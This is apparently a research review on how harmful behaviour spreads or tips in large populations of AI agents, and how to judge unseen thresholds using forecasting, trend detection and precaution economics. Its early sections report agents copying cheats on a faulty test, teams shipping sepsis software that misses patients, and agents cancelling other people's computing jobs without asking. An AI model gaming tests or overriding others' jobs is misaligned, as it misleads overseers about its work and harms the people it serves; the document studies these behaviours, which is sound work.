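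Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to do either. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the agents that were free to choose cheated.

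R was roughly 2 on the first problem, since four or five of a cheater's six neighbours were free to choose and a cheating neighbour raised the rate by 42 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because many of these agents had more than one cheating neighbour. On the second problem, R was close to zero with the same model and the same kinds of network.

Some of the cheating cannot have come from contact with a cheater. At most six of the 191 free agents (3%) were neighbours of the planted cheater, yet 11% cheated in the first round. A separate experiment suggests a reason, since 14% of agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, even though they had not seen anyone else cheat.

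Warnings lowered R if they came early enough. When the planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. But in small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already recorded as accepted. Clearing an agent's memory also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

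### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

A group can also do worse than a single agent even when no habit spreads between its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same model. Both had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

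With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A team's result on one task is therefore a poor guide to how the same team will do on another.

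The manager gave each coder one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. If nine agents each had an independent 30% chance of testing the whole program, at least one would do so 96% of the time, so working in a team must have changed how the agents behaved. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points. Another AI model labelled these behaviours and had to support each label with a quotation, but it had been shown how each run ended, which may have biased it. On the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

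The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams of agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent that served everyone achieved 64%. Agents running some other models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

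Larger groups also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. About two to four agents per group were active at either size. Different group sizes had different jobs and budgets, which may explain some of the change. Adding a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value brought groups of four and eight above the single agent's level, but not groups of 16.

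### How few agents can overturn a convention

Groups of agents also settle on shared conventions, and a determined minority can change them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents met in random pairs and each chose a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered their last few meetings and did not know they belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds for most models.

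A group's choice was often predictable, even when individual agents had no clear preference. Llama 3.1 agents without memory chose the letter M over Q 51% of the time, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The researchers then started groups on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to change the whole group's choice.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the weaker letter | To overturn the stronger letter |
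|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 | 16 |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

The critical share ranged from 2% to 67%, except for Llama 3.1, whose agents abandoned the weaker letter even with no committed agents. The models are old and each figure comes from ten runs or fewer, but the figures vary too much to suggest a typical critical share.

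De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found similar tipping points for opinions. They showed each agent a list of everyone else's opinions and asked it to choose one of two. The probability of choosing the first was

P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m runs from −1, if everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, if everyone holds the first. β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, a group can stay with an opinion that its members would not favour if they started evenly divided. In one case, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and changed the majority opinion, which stayed changed after they left. The agents saw only a list of opinions, with no arguments or facts to weigh, so they may have conformed more than they would in real work.

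In this model, a group tips when the ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents reaches a threshold. A group ten times as large needs ten times as many stubborn agents, so growth alone does not bring it closer to tipping.

### Does the number of agents matter by itself?

Most of these experiments show that agents strongly influence those they are in contact with, but this does not establish a threshold in the number of agents. Vaid tested group size separately and found almost no effect. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and two of 159 cheated in teams of 256. Srinivasan and colleagues kept their software teams at nine. The computing-budget groups in *Worse Together* grew only fourfold, and participation fell without a clear jump.

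Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number of agents over several orders of magnitude. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of up to five meetings, then used those probabilities to simulate the name game without running the model again. As groups grew, they settled on the same word more often, until they always did. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

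Larger groups of agents can settle more reliably on a favoured word. In a small group, a few early matches can decide the outcome by chance, while in a large group such accidents average out. In one example with GPT-4o, the share of groups that chose the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. The bias was already visible in small groups, so this effect differs from a habit that suddenly begins to spread.

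Size can also matter because a larger team is more likely to contain an agent that starts the cheating. Two of Vaid's 314 agents with empty records cheated, which suggests a rate of about 0.6%, though two cases are too few to measure it well. At that rate, a team of 7 has a 4% chance of containing a first cheater, and a team of 256 has an 80% chance. If R is above 1, cheating will then spread in most large teams and few small ones, even though each agent is equally likely to start it in a team of either size.

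To distinguish a threshold in group size from influence between neighbours, researchers could give the same task to groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with one planted cheater in each. In half the groups, each agent would see the work of six others, and in the other half, each would see everyone's work. If only the number of contacts matters, group size should make little difference in the six-contact groups once they are well above ten agents, while cheating in the fully connected groups should rise sharply when they exceed about 1/p agents. A sudden rise in the six-contact groups would mean that group size itself changes how agents behave. Groups without a planted cheater would show how much cheating starts by itself. The experiment would need a kind of cheating that agents seldom copy, because at the rates Vaid measured, 1/p would be only a few agents.

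Such an experiment would take a lot of compute. Running 74 scenarios from *Worse Together* once each with teams of Claude Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens, and the largest teams had 52 agents. The shortcut that Flint and colleagues used takes far less compute, but it works because an agent choosing between two words, with a memory of five meetings, can be in only 1,365 states, whereas an agent that writes software can be in far too many to list.

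## How to judge whether an unseen threshold deserves attention now

Experiments with thousands of agents are expensive, and so are precautions against a harm nobody has observed. People can also imagine far more thresholds than anyone could investigate, so they need a way to choose. Most of the forecasters who were wrong about carbon dioxide, ozone or antibiotics had misjudged the answer to at least one of six questions.

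### Six questions

1. *What is the mechanism, and how does the harm grow with the quantity?* An analyst should write the harm as a formula, however rough, and list the processes it omits. Advocates of combined antibiotics multiplied two small probabilities and overlooked plasmids, which can carry resistance to both drugs.
2. *What holds the harm down now, and how much more can it take?* The answer needs a rate as well as a total. Scientists who trusted the sea to absorb carbon dioxide knew roughly how much it could hold, but not how slowly the surface water passes carbon to the depths.
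3. *How fast is the quantity growing?* Arrhenius assumed that coal burning would stay constant, and his date for a doubling of carbon dioxide was wrong by a factor of about 15.
4. *How long would it take to detect the harm?* A Scandinavian network of 15 stations looked for rising carbon dioxide where the readings varied most, and found only noise.
5. *How long are the response and the lag?* The original Montreal Protocol only halved the production of gases that last for about a century, so chlorine would have kept accumulating.
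6. *Can anyone imitate the large scale cheaply today?* Ångström's tube held nearly the right amount of carbon dioxide but had no thin, cold upper layer, so it gave the wrong answer about the atmosphere.

Scientists can try to measure the capacity of a natural sink. Other sinks are human activities, which can stop suddenly. Satellite operators prevent collisions by steering, and many simulations of future debris assume that steering always works. Thiele and colleagues calculated that without steering, two satellites in a 30 km thick shell at an altitude of about 550 km would come within 10 metres of each other about every 11 days. Such a figure indicates how much stress a system is under even if nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one. Thiele and colleagues also warn that people tend to accept the conditions they grew up with as normal, and therefore recommend comparing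 today's orbits with the nearly pristine ones of decades ago.

Human review of AI conversations is a sink of this kind. Suppose software flags one conversation in 100,000, and a company's reviewers can read 10,000 flagged conversations a day. They can keep up as long as the service handles up to a billion conversations a day. At ten billion, they would miss 90% of the flagged ones, even if neither the model nor the software had changed.

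### How long until the threshold

If a quantity grows g-fold each year, then after T years it is g^T times its present level. If the threshold is F times the present level, the quantity reaches it after

T = ln F / ln g years

The threshold deserves attention now if T, the time left before the quantity reaches it, is shorter than the total time needed to detect the problem, respond to it and wait out the lag. If T is longer, people can wait for the first signs and still act in time.

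Suppose some harm from AI would begin at 1,000 times today's scale. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the threshold is 7.5 years away. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would put the threshold 4.5 years away. Both estimates come from Epoch AI. Capacity to run agents has grown faster because, as Bogaart and colleagues explain, new chips can improve at running models by much more than their raw speed suggests. If detecting the harm takes one year and responding takes four, with no lag, only a harm that depends on the capacity to run agents is urgent.

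The distance of 1,000 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for any harm from AI. The table shows how the answer changes if the true distance is 100 or 10,000.

| Distance to the threshold | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's scale | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 times | 10.1 | 6.0 |

If detecting and responding to a harm takes five years, a threshold is urgent when it is less than g^5 times the current quantity, where g is the annual growth factor. That limit is about 98 times the current quantity at 2.5-fold growth and 2,060 times at 4.6-fold growth. A threshold 100 times away is therefore urgent at the faster rate and borderline at the slower one, while a threshold 10,000 times away is not urgent at either rate. An analyst who doesn't know where a threshold is may still be able to say whether it could plausibly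 be within the limit.

The same two numbers show how far the quantity will exceed the threshold if people wait for the harm itself. If no sign of harm appears until the quantity crosses the threshold, and people then need five years to detect the harm and respond, the quantity will have reached 98 or 2,060 times the threshold by the time the response takes effect.

Whether a threshold deserves attention now can depend more on which quantity has to grow than on how much it has to grow. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, use would grow a thousandfold in ten months, though such growth cannot last long. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over about two years could run tens to hundreds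 of millions of agents that use the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion that use a cheaper one. Switching to the cheaper model could therefore increase the number of agents by an order of magnitude without any new chips. But the spread of a harmful behavior depends on how many other agents each agent interacts with, and that number may not grow at all.

Growth rates also change. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and extending that rate would have put a thousandfold increase 3.9 years away. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. If capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold for one more year and 2.5-fold each year after that, the thousandfold increase takes 6.9 years, and the harm in the example is no longer urgent.

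Four years is a reasonable guess for how long a response takes if it needs a new law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Other responses have been much faster or slower. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, while industrial countries took 22 years from the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons to stop making them. If a response were to take 22 years, every entry in the table would be urgent.

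### How long detection takes

One year for detection may be optimistic as well. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the number of years of monthly measurements needed to detect a steady trend:

n = [(3.3σ / |ω|) × √((1+φ)/(1−φ))]^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random variation from month to month, and ω is the trend per year. The autocorrelation φ measures how much of one month's deviation carries over to the next. It is 0 if the months are independent and close to 1 if an unusually high month is nearly always followed by another.

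Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as detected if the estimate is more than twice its standard error, which is the usual 95% confidence. The figure of 3.3 is used because the true trend has to be about 3.3 times the standard error to be detected nine times out of ten.

Suppose the readings vary by 10%, the trend is 5% a decade, or 0.5% a year, and the autocorrelation φ between months is 0.5. Then 3.3 × 10/0.5 is 66, multiplying by √3 gives 114, and raising that to the power of two-thirds gives about 23.5 years to detect the trend. If the months were independent, it would take 16.3 years, so an analyst who ignored the autocorrelation would underestimate the wait by about seven years.

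A trend of 1% a decade would take almost 69 years to detect in the same data. Halving the random variation shortens the wait by 37%, so Keeling gained a lot by measuring carbon dioxide far from towns and forests. A change of instrument or a volcanic eruption can lengthen the wait by half or more, because it shifts the record up or down and an analyst may mistake the shift for part of the trend.

The forecast waiting time is uncertain. For ozone above Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years for a trend of 0.3% a year. If researchers had estimated the autocorrelation from two years of data, the 95% range would be 9 to 20 years.

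The formula assumes a steady trend, so it suits a slow change better than a quantity that multiplies every year. If a harm grows g-fold each year, people notice it when it rises above the noise, and an instrument ten times as sensitive lets them notice it ln 10 / ln g years earlier. This is 2.5 years at 2.5-fold growth and 1.5 years at 4.6-fold growth, so better measurement adds less warning time when the harm grows faster.

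Finding a change also does not establish its cause. In 1985 *Atmospheric chlorine and stratospheric ozone nonlinearities and trend detection* forecast that satellites might first detect a fall in ozone at a height of about 40 km between 1987 and 1990, long before total ozone fell much. It added that natural variation might hide the fall, and that changes in methane, temperature or the Sun could cause one without chlorine. Chlorine would alter ozone's daily cycle, which could identify it as the cause, but that change would not be measurable until about 2020. The loss actually first became obvious at 10 to 20 km over Antarctica.

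Harm from AI can be similarly hard to detect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Suppose two polls each question 1,000 people, and 10% report an incident in the first. The share would have to rise by about 2.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. A smaller rise could still mean several million more victims, since the country has more than 250 million adults.

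### Warning signs of a tipping point

If a harm is absent until a quantity crosses a threshold, tracking the harm gives no advance warning. Some systems may still behave differently as they approach the threshold. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) describe signs that could appear in lakes, climates and brains, because the signs depend on the mathematics of losing stability and not on the details of each system.

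A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. As it approaches a tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken, so it takes longer to recover. Physicists call this critical slowing down. The simplest model of it is

next deviation = a × present deviation + random shock

where a is the share of a deviation that remains after one time step. If the shocks have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the deviations is σ²/(1 − a²). As recovery slows, a rises towards 1 and the variance grows without limit. It is 1.3σ² when a is 0.5, 5.3σ² when a is 0.9 and about 50σ² when a is 0.99.

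An observer can therefore look for slower recovery, higher autocorrelation (equal to *a* in this model) or larger fluctuations. In a simulated fish population, Scheffer and colleagues raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, close to the point of collapse. The autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation grew almost sixfold. Researchers have also found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, and larger swings in the brain's electrical activity minutes before an epileptic seizure.

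Scheffer and colleagues list several ways warning signs can fail. A rare shock may tip a system that is still far from its tipping point, or conditions may change too fast for any sign to develop. The signs also appear before milder thresholds that cause no collapse. Even a correct sign may come too late to act on.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings argue that researchers make a mistake similar to the prosecutor's fallacy when they look for warning signs only in historical systems that later collapsed. In court, the fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that tipped by chance, with no approaching threshold, and found that the usual statistics gave too many false positives. A run of shocks in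 one direction can tip a stable system, and it also looks like slow recovery from disturbance, which is one of the usual warning signs.

Most alarms can also be false if real tipping points are uncommon. Suppose 5 of 100 lakes are approaching one, and a test detects four of them but also raises the alarm for 10% of the others. Only four of its 13 or 14 alarms will be right. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) therefore argues that anyone who proposes a warning signal should also estimate how often it will miss a collapse or give a false alarm. Boettiger and Hastings add in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) that transitions caused purely by chance may never be detectable in advance.

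An experiment avoids bias in the choice of examples because researchers decide beforehand which system to disturb. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added large predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is the best evidence for the method, but it comes from one lake, and the food web was already reorganising when the signs appeared.

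Early warning signals have done less well in later tests on ordinary data. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), O'Brien and colleagues examined plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most of the indicators did no better than chance. Predicting when a threshold will be crossed is harder still. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used such signals to forecast that the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north would collapse around the middle of this century. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) varied the data and assumptions behind forecasts of this kind and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

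Rapid growth leaves little time to collect data. If a quantity grows 2.5-fold a year, the last tenfold increase before a threshold takes two and a half years, enough for 30 monthly readings. With 30 readings, an autocorrelation estimate of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.12, nearly as large as the whole rise in autocorrelation in the simulated fish population.

The method may work better on groups of AI agents than on lakes. R is the average number of others to whom each agent passes a bad habit. As R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average outbreak becomes five times as large. Researchers can plant the habit in one agent in each of many small groups and count how many agents end up with it. That count would rise steeply before R reached 1, and the rise would have a known mechanism, unlike a rise in the variance of some general measure.

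### Imitating the large scale

When a harm depends on how many others each agent meets, researchers can test for it by raising that number without running more agents. Similarly, a simulation can reproduce the crowding of a much larger satellite fleet by packing a few satellites into a smaller volume.

If a sink is absorbing the harm, testers can shrink it. For example, a company that relies on a monitor to catch its agents' mistakes can switch the monitor off in a closed test environment, where no mistake can reach a customer. The test shows how much the monitor catches, although agents may behave differently in a test. For rare failures, testers can measure near misses or use a version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference.

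Each of these methods reproduces one feature of the large scale and leaves others out. Packing agents together, for example, does not reproduce the new kind of user who arrives only when a service becomes popular. Before relying on an imitation, an analyst should therefore check that it includes the process the suspected mechanism depends on. If the harm is simple enough, a worst-case calculation avoids this problem, like the one used to check whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

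### Precaution, costs and open options

When a threshold is near enough to matter but nobody can test for it, people disagree about how to decide. Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures if damage could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions would make anyone who wants to expand an activity prove that it is safe.

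The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid every choice, because precautions carry risks of their own. A ban on nitrites in bacon, for example, would have reduced one cause of cancer but increased the risk of botulism. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration avoids this objection because it only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay, but for the same reason it gives little guidance on how much to spend.

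Under cost–benefit analysis, a precaution that costs c and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p is worth taking when pL is greater than c. For example, a precaution that costs 50 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 5%. For an unseen threshold, though, nobody may be able to tell a probability of 1% from one of 10%, and this precaution is worth taking only at the higher figure.

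Economists also give less weight to losses that lie further in the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of 1,000 in fifty years counts as 87 today, while at 1% it counts as 608. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a harm with a long lag, such as warming from carbon dioxide, seems to deserve attention now. The rate matters much less for a threshold five years away, where the same loss counts as 784 at 5% and 951 at 1%.

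In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed that when a decision cannot be reversed and people will learn more later, the ordinary calculation omits the value of waiting. Suppose expanding an activity brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods, with a 20% chance of a permanent loss of 70. Expanding now is worth 20 − 0.2 × 70 = 6, which seems better than never expanding. If a study during the first period would reveal whether expansion causes the loss, people could instead wait and expand in the second period only if it is safe. Waiting gives up the first gain of 10 but is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than expanding now.

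Waiting is better in this example even though expansion passes the usual test, and this is true even for someone who isn't especially cautious. But it depends on the study working. If the study would reveal nothing, expanding in the second period would bring a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 14, so nobody would do it. Waiting would then be worth nothing, and expanding at once would be better.

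The argument can also favour delaying a precaution. Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that money spent on cleaner factories is as hard to recover as a damaged environment, so waiting before spending it has some value. Whether that value outweighs the benefit of acting early depends on the case.

Arrow and Fisher's approach is still the most useful of the three for unseen thresholds, because people can often find out whether a step can be undone and whether they will learn anything by waiting. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once the company has published them. The same suspicion about a model's behaviour at scale is therefore a better reason to delay publishing its weights than to delay offering it as a service.

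### Matching the response to the evidence

The less burdensome a measure is, the lower the probability of harm needed to justify it. Sceptics could object that anyone can invent a threshold, that past controversies produced many false alarms, and that every growing industry would face endless restrictions if a proposed mechanism were enough to justify them. This objection is much stronger against burdensome measures than against light ones.

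Suppose a harm would cost 1,000, and each measure in the table would prevent it completely. The costs are only illustrative.

| Measure | Cost | Worthwhile if the harm's probability is above | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 1 | 0.1% | A mechanism specific enough to test, and a result that could change somebody's decision |
| Preparation | 20 | 2% | Signs that the threshold could be near enough to leave too little time |
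| Restriction | 200 | 20% | A measured sign that the mechanism is at work at a dangerous rate, such as a sink that is failing |

The figure for measurement is too generous, because a measurement prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. But the gap between the rows is so large that evidence far too weak to justify a restriction can easily justify a measurement. Laws that require developers to report large training runs belong mostly in the first row.

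Preparation means shortening the response time before anyone knows whether a response will be needed. A company that runs many agents could build and rehearse a way to cut the connections between them. If that reduced the response time in the earlier example from four years to one, detection and response would take two years in total. A threshold at 1,000 times the current level would then no longer be urgent at either growth rate.

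American officials rejected this kind of preparation in 1976, when they decided against storing the swine flu vaccine because distributing it would take too long. They could have stored it and spent money on faster distribution.

A restriction can be justified before any harm is visible. By 1974, the evidence against chlorofluorocarbons was strong enough to justify one, and waiting to observe the damage would have meant living with it for generations. The case for acting early on feared metal shortages was much weaker, because rising prices would give an early warning.

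Small costs also add up. Investigating 1,000 imagined thresholds at a cost of 1 each would cost as much as the harm itself, so it makes sense to start with measurements that bear on many suspected harms at once, such as a good record of what agents do. A harm that isn't urgent today should get a review date. In the example with 2.5-fold growth, the threshold is 7.5 years away and detection and response take five, so the review can safely wait two and a half years.
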